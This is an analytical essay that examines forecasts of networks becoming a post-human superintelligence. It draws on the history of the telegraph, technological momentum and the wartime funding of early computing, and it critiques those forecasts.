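# Claims that digital networks will become a post-human superintelligence, and the case against them

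## The claim and what it has to show

A network superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect made up of many connected computers, people or AI programs. It would belong to the network as a whole rather than to any one part, and it would greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain people care about. The idea is older than the computer. Nineteenth-century writers expected the telegraph to give rise to a mind of some sort. The internet revived that expectation in the 1990s, and the spread of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate software tools as well as to produce text, has revived it again in the 2020s.

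Since 1993 some authors have tied this idea to a forecast that the steady growth of computing will carry society past the human stage, whether or not anyone chooses it. The combined claim is about both minds and history, and people who argue over it are often arguing about different parts.

### The argument in four steps

Written out, the forecast runs like this:

1. Computing, and the networks that connect it, grow at a steady rate.
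2. Nothing is likely to stop that growth.
3. Enough connected computing becomes more intelligent than any human.
4. Society then passes into a post-human state.

Steps three and four use three terms that need defining. The *superintelligence* in step three is, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book of that name, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every human at chess but does nothing else doesn't qualify. *Post-human* describes a state in which humans no longer set the course of events, or have changed beyond what people now call human. The second can happen without the first, since people might alter themselves deliberately and stay in charge. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 paper imagined computer networks that "wake up", used *singularity* to mean the point at which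 greater-than-human intelligence exists and earlier models of the future stop working.

Step three also needs a *mechanism*, meaning a specified process by which connecting parts would produce an ability that the parts lack. For example, a thermostat can detect that a room has fallen below 20 degrees and a boiler can heat the room, but neither can hold it at 20 degrees alone. Wired together, they can, because the thermostat closes a switch that starts the boiler when the room is cold and opens it again when the room is warm. Ten thousand thermostats wired only to one another would not keep a single room warm. The number of connections therefore explains very little without an account of what passes along them and what it does at the other end.

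Each step can be true even if the next is false. Suppose computing has grown by a constant percentage each year, doubling every two years and so growing about a thousandfold in twenty. That growth reflects what people have built and bought so far. Legislation, a shortage of electricity or a loss of investor confidence could still end it, so step two needs its own argument.

Even if step two is granted and the growth continues indefinitely, the result might be only a thousand times as much video and bookkeeping. Step three requires that at some quantity the network becomes a different kind of thing, and a curve of operations per second cannot establish that. A defender of step three can fairly point out that in recent AI, more computing has gone with more capable systems. But engineers got those results by training particular models on particular data, which is a different mechanism from connecting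 computers.

Even a real superintelligence would not be enough to establish step four. Its owners might keep it isolated, or governments might use it as an adviser and keep making the decisions themselves. Whether society becomes post-human depends on who controls what, which is at least partly a political matter.

Even if an early step of the argument fails, what the later steps predict could still happen. A single laboratory could build a superintelligence in one data center, without the wider network contributing to its intelligence. So refuting the network argument does not show that superintelligence will never exist.

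A forecast that requires several steps is also less likely than it seems. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it happen, should give the whole forecast about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80 per cent figure is only illustrative, but the example shows why confidence in the first step, which is the easiest to document, should not simply carry over to the fourth.

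Few authors defend all four steps with equal care. The inventor Ray Kurzweil puts much of his effort into the first two, which he supports with what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Vinge is mostly interested in the last two. Writers on the global brain hold that people, computers and the links between them form one information-processing system that works like a brain for the planet. They defend a version of step three, and can do so without assuming any particular growth curve for hardware. Historians of technology have developed a weaker version of step two, supported by detailed case histories.

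### Technological momentum

The American historian Thomas P. Hughes (1923–2014) studied large technical systems, especially electric power. He used the word "system" broadly. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), he counts investment banks, regulatory agencies, university engineering departments and public opinion among the components of electric power, along with turbines and high-voltage grids.

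A young system takes much of its shape from the society around it. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single electricity supply, with a few large stations and low costs. Greater London had 65 utilities and 70 generating stations running on ten frequencies, so a Londoner might use several kinds of electricity in a day. Hughes traced the difference to Parliament, which from 1882 onward had passed laws that kept electricity supply within parish and county boundaries, because a local government could not regulate a system that reached beyond its territory. He found no technical reason, since British engineers were competent and could buy German and American machines.

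A large technical system becomes hard to redirect as capital, staff, skills and interests gather around it, an effect Hughes called *technological momentum*. *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes*, in The New Atlantis, quotes him comparing the behaviour of mature systems to "inertia of motion" and tracing the mass behind it mainly to the organisations and people with a stake in the system. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, a commentary on his 1983 book *Networks of Power*, mentions engineers who have learned one way of approaching problems, factories that make the specialised machines, and banks and investors with fortunes in the physical plant. Society and the system influence each other throughout, but society's influence is greater at first and the system's grows as it matures.

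### The first case: petrol from coal

Hughes first set out the idea in a 1969 article, *Technological Momentum in History*, which follows high-pressure hydrogenation in Germany from 1898 to 1933. Hydrogenation combines a substance with hydrogen, in this case under great heat and pressure and with a catalyst. BASF, the chemical company that became part of the IG Farben combine in 1925, learned to hydrogenate nitrogen on an industrial scale to make ammonia, which is used in fertiliser and, in wartime, explosives. Schoenemann, writing in the chemistry journal *Chimia*, puts the capacity of the Leuna works in 1917 at 100,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, which required 10,000 cubic metres of nitrogen and 30,000 of hydrogen every hour.

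When the First World War ended, the company lost its wartime demand but still had the pressure vessels, the gas plant, and the chemists and engineers who knew how to run them. According to Hughes, the staff looked for other products they could make with the same skills and equipment, and turned first to methanol and then to liquid fuel, made by reacting coal with hydrogen under pressure. Krammer (1978), in *Fueling the Third Reich*, also finds that ammonia synthesis laid the chemical groundwork for German petrol, and adds that making petrol from coal had an obvious attraction for a country with plenty of coal and little oil. The chemist Friedrich Bergius had already devised the basic process for coal, which Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, ranks as the most advanced of several German methods for turning coal into fuel. BASF's chemists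 began work on an industrial version in 1924, and in June 1926 Carl Bosch, who headed IG Farben, decided to build a large plant at Leuna.

The costs nearly ended the project, according to *The Magnifying Glass*, an essay from the Berlin cultural centre Haus der Kulturen der Welt. IG Farben needed guaranteed sales, and in the Gasoline Agreement of 1933 it sought them from a government whose party had recently agitated against the company and denounced Bosch as a liberal. Existing plant and trained chemists had pushed the process forward, and the need for a market then tied the company to the only customer able to guarantee one.

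How far momentum explains this is debatable. Hayes, in *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch*, calls Hughes's article excellent and path-breaking but says his own book on IG Farben supersedes it. He also cites evidence that the company had not recovered its costs by 1945, which looks more like momentum than sound commercial calculation, though firms sometimes misjudge their investments. But Hayes gives individuals a large role too. Bosch opposed the Nazis, while his colleague Carl Krauch used his expertise to serve them.

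*Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis* puts German output from coal and tar hydrogenation at 18 million tonnes between 1939 and 1945. By the same account, German industry stopped making synthetic fuel after the war because the Potsdam conference of July 1945 prohibited it. The Allies maintained that the Nazi government had created the industry for strategic reasons. That is a fair description of the expansion, but the work at Leuna began years before 1933. The ban does show that even the industry from which Hughes drew the concept could be shut down, although it took Germany's defeat to do it.

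### Momentum is weaker than self-driven progress

Many forecasts assume *self-driven progress*, the idea that technology advances by a law of its own, whatever people and institutions decide. This is a stronger claim than Hughes's concept. It often appears alongside technological determinism, which Hughes describes as the belief that hardware and software are the ultimate cause of social change. He noted that forecasters since the Second World War had announced atomic, computer and information revolutions, each expected to bring dramatic social changes.

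Unlike self-driven progress, which concerns what moves the technology, determinism concerns how the technology affects everyone else. *Momentum*, an introductory essay on Hughes's concept, describes an older theory that combined them, in which science determined the course of technology and technology determined the organisation of society. The strongest form of the network forecast needs self-driven progress to get from step one to step two, and determinism to get to step four.

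Hughes accepted neither. In an American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he rejected the idea that technology is a juggernaut dragging a helpless society behind it, citing the small-town councils of Victorian England that held up electrification for years. But he thought mature systems were hard to stop. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) reports his view that disrupting momentum takes something on the scale of a war. It also cites later work in which social and regulatory movements, together with technical change, altered the course of systems, and adds that mature systems can decline, as electric streetcars did in the United States and coal did in Britain. Momentum and self-driven progress may feel much the same to someone who has to live with a mature system for the next ten years, but they support quite different forecasts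 over fifty, because momentum has causes that people can identify and sometimes remove.

Momentum also keeps a system on its existing path. The Society Pages carries a complaint that Hughes's label implies movement but often describes paralysis, which programmers call lock-in. Hughes's own research supports the complaint. The inventor Elmer Sperry, whose biography he wrote, rarely found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line to develop a new device, and many times had to create his own firm. If step two rests only on momentum, then momentum is a reason to expect more computing of the present kind but not a new kind of mind, and it may even be a reason to expect resistance to one.

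Belief in self-driven progress can still feed real momentum, though. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that, even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. Investors who think that growth in computing is inevitable will pay for more of it, and engineers will train for the jobs. Step two could then come true for a while because enough people acted on it. This would still be momentum in Hughes's sense, lasting only as long as people kept paying.

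### The objections

Critics raise three objections to the forecast. First, people made similar predictions about earlier electric networks, and those networks did not become minds. Second, governments paid for early electronic computers for military purposes, so the growth of computing depends on human decisions and is not a law of technology. Third, defenders of the forecast have not explained how connecting computers would produce an intelligence that none of the computers has.

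## The telegraph, radio and the world brain people expected from them

The historical precedents count more heavily against the modern forecast if earlier writers predicted the same thing. The parallel with the internet is close if they expected the telegraph to become a superintelligence, since it only carried messages, but looser if they meant something vaguer by "brain".

### From Hawthorne to McLuhan

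An early version appears in Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The House of the Seven Gables* (1851). Clifford Pyncheon, who has spent years shut away from the world, boards a train in wild excitement after leaving his cousin dead in an armchair. He tells an old gentleman on board that electricity has turned the world of matter into a great nerve, and then that "the round globe is a vast head, a brain, instinct with intelligence". He is talking about the telegraph, whose wire runs beside the track. Hawthorne hardly presents this as a sober forecast. Clifford has just spoken with equal enthusiasm about mesmerism and spirit-rapping, and his sister, travelling with him, thinks he is already mad. The old gentleman agrees that the telegraph is an excellent thing, especially for catching bank robbers, provided "the speculators in cotton and politics" don't get hold of it.

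The essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson made the same comparison in his own voice. In a passage that James Carey quotes in *Communication as Culture*, he wrote that American civilisation and the ideas of the transcendentalists, his philosophical circle, were "reducing the earth to a brain" by means of the telegraph and steam. He seems to have meant that human thought was taking over the planet, not that the planet would start thinking for itself.

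Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, recounts that the first working Atlantic cable, completed in 1858, was too slow for commercial use and failed after three weeks, and that the Boston Courier then asked whether it had been a humbug. When engineers completed a lasting cable in July 1866, the New York Evening Post predicted, much more modestly than Clifford, that the cable would tend to equalise prices and remove some of the uncertainty from trade between America and Europe.

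In the 1870s the economist Henry Charles Carey thought electricity closely resembled the brain power of a community. He pictured the population as a great battery to which each person contributes a pair of plates. He expected prosperity and moral improvement to follow once everyone stood in the right relation to everyone else, as teacher and learner or producer and consumer.

Kennedy's *When Woman is Boss* (1926), an interview for Collier's magazine, quotes the inventor Nikola Tesla as saying that wireless, perfectly applied, would convert the whole earth "into a huge brain". Snopes' *Did Nikola Tesla Describe Cell Phones in 1926?* (2021) confirms that the quotation is genuine, but people who repeat it usually leave out Tesla's next remark, that the earth is a brain already because all things are parts of one rhythmic whole. On his view, then, radio would not create a mind where none had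 been. He expected people to see and hear one another instantly at any distance, using a device that fits in a vest pocket, and aircraft to fly on power sent through the air. He also expected nations to live in harmony, since he blamed most human suffering on the size of the globe and the lack of close contact between its inhabitants. The vest-pocket device now exists, but it has not brought the harmony he expected.

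H. G. Wells had the most practical plan. *World Brain* (1938) collects essays and lectures in which he called for a permanent World Encyclopaedia, with a standing editorial staff to sort, summarise and compare contributions from universities everywhere. Microfilm would let any student read an exact copy of any document at home. He compared the encyclopaedia to a cerebral cortex and the universities to the ganglia, or clusters of nerve cells, that it would coordinate. Wells came close to specifying a mechanism, but the editors would be ordinary scholars and the result would be a reference work, which he hoped would give people a common picture of the world and so make peace possible. He called this mental organisation of the world as inevitable as anything can be in human affairs, yet he wanted a society to promote it and worried that its early backers might treat it as their own property.

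The palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected the outcome to be a mind in the full sense. He used the word *noosphere* for a layer of thought forming around the earth. In 1945 he described the drawing together of humanity, which he called planetisation, as irreversible and irresistible. In his account, communications technology supports this process, but the process itself is biological and ends in a new level of consciousness belonging to the planet. Nobody has said what measurement would show whether such a consciousness had arrived, so his forecast is hard to judge a failure or a success.

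In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke borrowed Wells's phrase "World Brain" for a superintelligent computer that he predicted would exist by 2100. It would include a World Library, which people in developed countries would be able to consult from terminals at home by 2000. Clarke suggested putting the World Brain in the former war rooms of the United States and the Soviet Union.

Two years later the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan wrote as though the change had already happened. In *Understanding Media* he said that after more than a century of electric technology, "we have extended our central nervous system ...". *Communication as Culture* also quotes him as saying that the computer promised "a Pentecostal condition of universal understanding and unity", and that the electronic age would drift naturally into "cosmic humanism" if people let it.

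Hardly anyone in this series predicted a network superintelligence. Most used the brain or the nervous system as an image for fast contact, and expected contact to make people wiser or kinder. Teilhard predicted a planetary mind, but he was talking about consciousness, not performance. Clarke's machine would count as a superintelligence, but it would be in a single room, not spread across a network, and he expected it by 2100. So critics overstate the record if they say that people have been predicting network superintelligence since the telegraph and have been wrong every time. The recurring prediction was that wide, fast connection would greatly improve humanity's mental or moral condition, with very little explanation of how.

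### An inherited promise

Carey and Quirk (1970) argue in *The Mythos of the Electronic Revolution* that people keep taking that step because they expect each new technology to deliver what the previous one was supposed to but didn't. Carey later included a revised version of the essay in *Communication as Culture*.

Americans first hoped that steam would bring social unity. Charles Fraser, an orator in Charleston, praised it as the agent that would subdue prejudice and unite every part of the country. The Civil War followed, and then industrial slums, depressions and class conflict. But in the last third of the nineteenth century, a new group of writers decided that electricity was fundamentally different from machinery, and would therefore bring the decentralised industry, contact with nature and democratic community that machinery had not. Henry Charles Carey had made the same shift. As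 a younger man he had expected a union of farming and industry to bring harmony between regions, and when that didn't happen he restated the hope in the language of electricity.

The sequence repeated in the twentieth century. The Scottish town planner Patrick Geddes thought electric power would help bring in an age of "life, personality and citizenship", and his followers campaigned for public power in the United States. In the 1930s the federal government built dams and power stations through the Tennessee Valley Authority, and David Lilienthal, in his dedicatory address, promised the valley "a new kind of civilization". Carey and Quirk judge that the Authority became one more bureaucracy attached to the status quo. By the time they were writing, people had the same hopes for computers and electronics, and McLuhan was the best-known spokesman for those hopes.

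Carey and Quirk also looked at who profited. While writers in the 1870s were describing the electrical future, Jay Gould and the Vanderbilts were fighting for control of the telegraph. Later the utility executive Samuel Insull used talk of a new civilisation as public relations for the power companies, which they regard as the real beneficiaries. They answer McLuhan with his Toronto colleague Harold Innis, who held that print and electricity extend control over territory and so favour commerce and empire. This matters for the last step of the modern forecast, because if Innis was right, a larger network mostly gives more reach to whoever runs it.

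Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023), in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, trace a close link between new media and imagined futures from the late nineteenth century, when people looked forward to a "wireless century", to the internet. They add that Silicon Valley's technology culture adopted McLuhan's ideas in a simplified form, as a kind of technological determinism.

I would not lean on this history for more than it can bear, a cautious critic might say, and the caution is fair.

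Carey and Quirk wrote about social harmony and decentralisation, and said little about machine intelligence. They also concentrated on the promises that failed. By their own account, mechanical industry delivered the power, productivity and economic expansion people had promised, and Tesla was right about the telephone. Forecasters have predicted what a network would carry much better than how it would affect people's minds.

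### What the Atlantic cable did to cotton prices

Steinwender checked the New York Evening Post's prediction about prices by studying the raw cotton trade between New York and Liverpool. Her subjects are more or less the cotton speculators Hawthorne's old gentleman was worried about.

Merchants bought cotton in New York and sold it in Liverpool, so they had to guess what it would fetch when it arrived. Before 28 July 1866, their news came by steamship and took between 7 and 15 days. The transatlantic telegraph cable cut this to about one day. Nobody could have planned around the date, because laying a lasting cable took five attempts over almost ten years and the ship's progress depended on the weather. Steinwender can therefore treat the connection as a kind of experiment. She used the New York Times and the Liverpool Mercury to collect prices for the same grade of cotton, along with shipments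 and the arrival dates of news, for 604 working days spanning the year before the connection and the year after.

On 30 September 1865, before the cable, demand from the Lancashire mills rose, and within two days the Liverpool cotton price went from 21.5 to 24 pence a pound. A ship that reached New York on 2 October carried prices from 23 September. The New York price jumped and exports increased only when news of the Liverpool rise arrived on 9 October.

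| New York to Liverpool | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of the news | 10.0 working days | 1.3 working days |
| Liverpool price minus New York price | 2.56 pence per pound | 1.65 pence per pound |
| Average daily exports | 460 bales | 632 bales |

The average price gap fell by 35 per cent and its variance by 93 per cent. Exports rose by 37 per cent and became more variable, because merchants now adjusted shipments to the mills' weekly demand. Steinwender puts the gain in efficiency at 8 per cent of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of that gain came from the steadier price gap.

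The American Civil War had ended only three months before her data begin, so a simple comparison of the two years could mislead. The result holds when she allows for freight costs and the supply of cotton reaching New York. In her most persuasive test, New York prices before the cable followed the Liverpool price that the latest ship had brought and showed no response to the previous day's Liverpool price, which nobody in New York could know. After the cable, they followed the telegraphed price and stopped responding to the ten-day-old price. A further test, which uses differences in ship speed and breakdowns of the cable, gives weaker evidence. Each extra day of delay goes with about 23 per cent more variance in the price gap, but the figure drops to about 15 per cent, with large statistical uncertainty, once she separates out the overall difference between the two years.

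This evidence covers one commodity, cotton, on one route. Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein (2021) note that only a few studies have estimated the telegraph's effect on differences in commodity prices, and that these concern countries separated by sea but linked by efficient shipping. A merchant who learns of a high price gains little if he can't move the goods. But the telegraph affected more than cotton. Wache (2023) finds that nineteenth-century cables more than doubled flows of capital from the United Kingdom, and *Communication as Culture* credits the telegraph with making standard time and a futures market in farm goods possible.

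The cotton case even has a mechanism of the kind the forecast needs. The cable carried a price to a merchant, who used it to predict demand and shipped more or less cotton accordingly. As a system, the two exchanges, the cable and the merchants kept prices closer to each other than either exchange could have with old news, much as a thermostat and a boiler together can hold a temperature. But this is a narrow ability, and the merchants did all the predicting.

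### How much the precedents prove

A series of failed forecasts makes the next one less credible without refuting it, and simple arithmetic shows which versions of the idea lose credibility. Suppose someone in 1850 considers three possibilities equally likely: fast connection across the world is enough to produce a mind, it is enough only if the network also contains computers, or it is never enough. Telegraph lines and radio then spread around the world and no mind appears. This rules out the first possibility. The other two both implied this outcome, so each rises from one-third to one-half, including the version that requires computers.

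The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a critic can't conclude from the failed telegraph forecasts that computer networks will fail too. The record does weaken the forecasts as evidence, because if people call every new network a brain, whatever its properties, their calling the latest one a brain doesn't help us judge whether it is one. Someone who believed in network superintelligence because many confident people had announced it should therefore believe in it less after reading Carey and Quirk. The history gives no such reason to doubt a belief based on a worked-out mechanism, so critics of that belief have to address the mechanism itself.

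### Carrying messages and processing them

The best reply to the precedents is that telegraphs only carry messages unchanged, while computers can also store them, compare them with other data and send out something new. On this view, the telegraph lacked a part that any thinking machine would need, so its failure to think was not a fair test of whether digital networks could.

This is right about the machinery, and it defeats the crude argument that computer networks must fail because telegraphs did. But writers in the 1870s also said, correctly, that their technology differed in kind from the last one. Electricity can supply power far from where it is generated, which a steam engine can't do. They were wrong to infer a new kind of society from this, because a real difference between two technologies doesn't by itself show what will follow from it.

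The reply also works less well for any theory that counts people as parts of the network. The telegraph system had merchants, editors and officials at its ends, and each could process information in ways no machine of the time could approach. If fast links between capable processors were enough to produce a superintelligence, the cotton trade of 1867 should already have produced one. A defender can answer that the links were too slow and the people too few. That may be true, but it makes the difference between the telegraph and digital networks one of degree rather than kind, so the defender has to say how much speed and how many people would be enough, and why.

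Even where the machines do all the processing, connecting them may add nothing to their intelligence. Suppose a company's computer calculates wages and sends the totals to a bank's computer, which updates the accounts. Both machines process information, and the link is useful. Connecting ten million such pairs would let them pay many more people, but no part of the network would be better at solving problems the first pair could not solve.

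## The wartime computers and who paid for the hardware

Machines that could store and process information, which a telegraph couldn't do, came out of government projects in the 1940s and 1950s. The second objection to the forecast is based on this history. If armies and weapons laboratories ordered the early computers for particular jobs, then the growth of computing began with purchases, which buyers can stop making.

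According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the government provided roughly three-quarters of the funding for the American computer field between 1945 and 1960. By 1950 this came to 15 to 20 million dollars a year, a small sum compared with spending on the missile programmes. AT&T, the telephone company, did most telecommunications research itself, for civilian purposes, so the objection applies more to the computers than to the lines that later connected them.

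### From Colossus to the ARPANET

The British government paid for Colossus, which helped codebreakers at Bletchley Park read messages that the German high command sent by teleprinter. German operators scrambled the messages with a machine whose wheels had an enormous number of possible settings. Colossus compared an intercepted message with the pattern from one wheel setting after another and counted the matches. An unusually high count suggested the right setting. Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer, and his team had a prototype working by the end of 1943. The cost is hard to establish because the government kept the project secret into the 1970s. The secrecy also limited the machine's influence, since outside engineers could not copy it. But Max Newman, who ran the section that used Colossus, later founded the computing laboratory at Manchester, where in June 1948 a team ran the first electronic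 computer to hold its program in its own memory.

In the United States, the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC. The Army wanted it to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim for a given range and conditions. The price rose from 61,700 dollars in the first contract to almost half a million, and the war ended before the machine was ready. Its first job, late in 1945, was an early calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Its designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, then started a company to sell computers, which Remington Rand bought in 1950. Even the first three machines of their commercial model, the Univac, were for the government, one for the Census Bureau and two for the Air Force's supply command.

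The mathematician John von Neumann built the next machine at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, with money from the Office of Naval Research and other agencies. Its cost was of the same order as ENIAC's, and it ran weather forecasts and hydrogen-bomb calculations. Operators originally had to rewire ENIAC for each new problem, but the Princeton machine stored its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so they only had to change what was in memory. Government and industry copied the design widely. Los Alamos built one version for nuclear weapons work, and the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research contractor, built another.

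The costs of the Whirlwind computer are much better documented. It began in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator, and Jay Forrester, who led the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), planned to finish in two years for 875,000 dollars. By March 1946 he wanted 1.9 million dollars for what had become a general-purpose computer fast enough to respond to events as they happened, and by 1947 he wanted almost 3 million. In 1949 Whirlwind took nearly 65 per cent of the naval office's budget for mathematical research. The Navy planned to cut Whirlwind's annual funding from 1.15 million dollars to 250,000 in 1951, which would probably have ended the project.

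The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test, in 1949, saved Whirlwind. The Air Force now needed a computer that could track incoming bombers by radar, and Whirlwind became the forerunner of its air-defence system, SAGE. At the peak, between 7,000 and 8,000 IBM employees worked on SAGE, and RAND trained hundreds of programmers for it. The project cost billions of dollars in total. The National Research Council credits SAGE with important contributions to computer graphics, digital communications, magnetic-core memory and time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once.

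The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the government had created after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, funded the ARPANET. Robert Taylor, who ran the agency's computing office, obtained about a million dollars to start it in 1966. He wanted researchers at different sites to share expensive computers. People often say the network was meant to survive a nuclear attack, but that was the aim of Paul Baran's earlier studies at RAND. The first message went from Los Angeles to Stanford in October 1969. Computers on the network cut messages into short blocks and sent each one separately, and the ARPANET showed that this method, called packet switching, worked on a large scale. Its researchers later designed the protocols of the internet.

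### The first customers for chips

The hardware trend also needed cheap components, whose origins Slomovic traces in *Anteing Up* (1988), a detailed history written for RAND. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an integrated circuit, with all its components on one piece of semiconductor, in September 1958. Slomovic points out that Kilby did this without government funding, although his employer had military buyers in mind. The armed services were paying for miniaturisation at the time, but they had backed other designs. The Army alone spent 26 million dollars on one of them, the Micromodule.

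Private customers were sceptical of integrated circuits, and IBM, the largest of these customers, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype of the Apollo guidance computer would use them, a choice that critics called reckless, according to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*. The Air Force then chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile. The table below uses Slomovic's figures for American shipments, which are estimates for the first three years. The amounts for other customers are her totals minus the government's purchases.

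| Year | Bought by the federal government (millions of dollars) | Bought by other customers (millions of dollars) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Government spending on integrated circuits rose every year and doubled between 1965 and 1968, but other customers' spending rose about ninefold over the same period. The difference surprised even people in the business. In 1964 one chip executive thought military and space customers might still be taking as much as 55 per cent in 1970.

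The moon programme perhaps gets too much public credit for this market. According to *1962*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the first chips in computers, the Apollo computer used 200,000 chips at 20 to 30 dollars each. That comes to 4 to 6 million dollars, about a twentieth of the 111 million the government spent on chips from 1962 to 1965. Unless the earliest chips cost far more, most of the money must have come from missiles and other projects.

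In the middle and late 1950s, the military paid roughly twice the private price for semiconductor devices and was ready to be the first buyer of new ones. The high prices encouraged manufacturers to enter the field, and filling large orders helped them learn to lower costs. The government also asked companies to license a second supplier, which spread technical knowledge. The online History of Computer Communications treats this support as essential to the start of the market. NASA dates the first commercial product, an amplifier for hearing aids, to 1964, two years after the Apollo announcement.

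### The argument of Barbrook and Cameron

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who taught at the University of Westminster in London, made the best-known version of the objection in *The Californian Ideology* (1995). They were writing against *Wired* magazine and its allies, who combined free-market economics with a belief that digital technology would bring about its own future. They describe the magazine's executive editor as equating the invisible hand of the market with Darwinian evolution. On that view, a government that interferes with technology defies nature and will only hurt itself.

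Barbrook and Cameron replied that private firms had played an important part in computing, but only within a mixed economy. Public agencies paid for the work at key moments, and the federal government funded the internet almost entirely for its first twenty years. Hobbyists invented the personal computer because they wanted cheap machines of their own. In France, the state created Minitel, a successful online network of a different kind. France Telecom launched it in 1981 and gave free terminals to anyone willing to do without a paper telephone directory, so that commercial and community services would have enough customers. Barbrook and Cameron concluded that the future of digital networks was undecided and that Europeans could choose a different one from California's. They also had little patience with the Extropians, a West Coast group who expected technology to make them post-human.

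Showing that the state paid for computers is enough to refute the claim that the market produced them alone, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that technology follows a law of its own. Someone who believes in such a law could say that the state was merely the means by which it operated, and that if the Pentagon hadn't paid, someone else would have. To refute that, a critic needs cases in which a funding decision made a lasting difference. Minitel is one, and Whirlwind nearly became another.

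### Some corrections

Several of the essay's historical claims are wrong. Barbrook told Schneider (2023), in an interview for *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and Cameron wrote the essay to promote a new master's course. They were too busy that year to do their own research in California, he said, so they relied on books, magazines and the internet, which may explain the errors.

They call Charles Babbage's Difference Engine the first computer, and say that private companies built it with a British government grant of £17,470. Babbage designed it to calculate tables by repeated addition. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences each go up by 2. The next difference is therefore 9, and adding it to 16 gives the next square, 25. This makes the Difference Engine a calculator for one class of problem. Babbage later designed a general-purpose computer,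 the Analytical Engine, but never built it.

Babbage did not finish the Difference Engine either. The engineer Joseph Clement made many of the parts, and the government gave up on the project in 1842. Barbrook himself says in his 2007 book that it ended in failure. If anything, the correction helps their conclusion. A powerful state spent a fortune on a machine to produce accurate tables for its navy, yet general-purpose computing did not arrive for another century.

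Barbrook and Cameron also write that IBM built "the first programmable digital computer" only after a request from the Defense Department during the Korean War. That machine, the IBM 701 or Defense Calculator, came after ENIAC, the Manchester machine and several others, but their point about IBM's motives stands. The National Research Council reports that IBM built the 701 partly because it was assured that the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore would each buy at least one. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and about 35 per cent in 1963.

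Their third example is the German engineer Konrad Zuse. In a note they say that he pioneered stored programs and electronic logic, and that Germany lost the chance to build the first electronic computer when the high command refused him money in 1941. By then Zuse already had a working programmable computer, the Z3, which used telephone relays and read its program from punched film. The refusal still mattered, because the authorities turned down the electronic successor that he and his colleague Helmut Schreyer had proposed.

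Zuse's work is also evidence against the essay's claim that people could only have invented the computer with massive state subsidies. He built his first machine in his parents' flat in Berlin, mostly with money from family and friends. At about the same time, John Atanasoff, a physicist in Iowa, built an electronic calculator for systems of equations with a few thousand dollars. Neither project led to an industry, which needed customers with far more money, but individuals evidently could come up with the idea and start building without military funding.

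### Thinking machines as a cover story

The essay had dealt with who paid for computers. Twelve years later, in *Imaginary Futures*, Barbrook (2007) took the argument further by asking why people came to see those computers as early versions of a mind.

Barbrook begins with the 1964 New York World's Fair, which his parents took him to when he was seven. In IBM's egg-shaped theatre, visitors watched a multimedia show about how computers solve problems the way people do. Outside the fair, IBM's machines were helping to plan nuclear war. Barbrook thinks the promise of artificial intelligence kept the public from noticing this, just as the promise of holidays on the moon made missiles more attractive and the promise of free electricity made reactors more attractive. Each new computer could then count as a step towards a thinking machine, and its present use hardly mattered.

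According to Barbrook, von Neumann held an early form of the hardware argument, believing that a computer would begin to think as its number of valves approached the number of neurons in the brain. In 1960 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote that it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's problem-solving within the decade. The prospect of thinking machines appealed to military sponsors because a researcher who programmed computers to guide missiles could regard the work as a contribution to science.

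SAGE's job was to direct interceptors against Soviet bombers, but Barbrook writes that it could order American bombers to destroy Soviet cities. He also credits Alan Turing with persuading Bletchley Park to fund electronic machines, though the initiative for Colossus came more from Newman and Flowers. These mistakes don't affect his account of the fair.

A more serious weakness is that he treats his explanation of why people liked the prediction as a reason to disbelieve it. A forecast may come true even if a company advertises it for disreputable reasons. Barbrook had better evidence in 2007, when he could point out that artificial intelligence had been a couple of decades away for more than forty years. Language models can now hold long conversations and write working programs, so his remark that computers never became intelligent needs much more defence than it did then. His account of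 motives is still useful for judging forecasts by companies that sell the hardware.

### Dyson and the numbers that copied themselves

The historian George Dyson, who grew up around the Institute for Advanced Study, reads the same events very differently. His history of von Neumann's machine, *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), doesn't play down the military side. The Institute's engineers got their computer, and the weapons designers used it for bomb calculations, one of which ran day and night for about two months in 1951. But Dyson is more interested in something neither group had asked for, the ability of instructions stored in memory as numbers to copy and change other numbers, including themselves.

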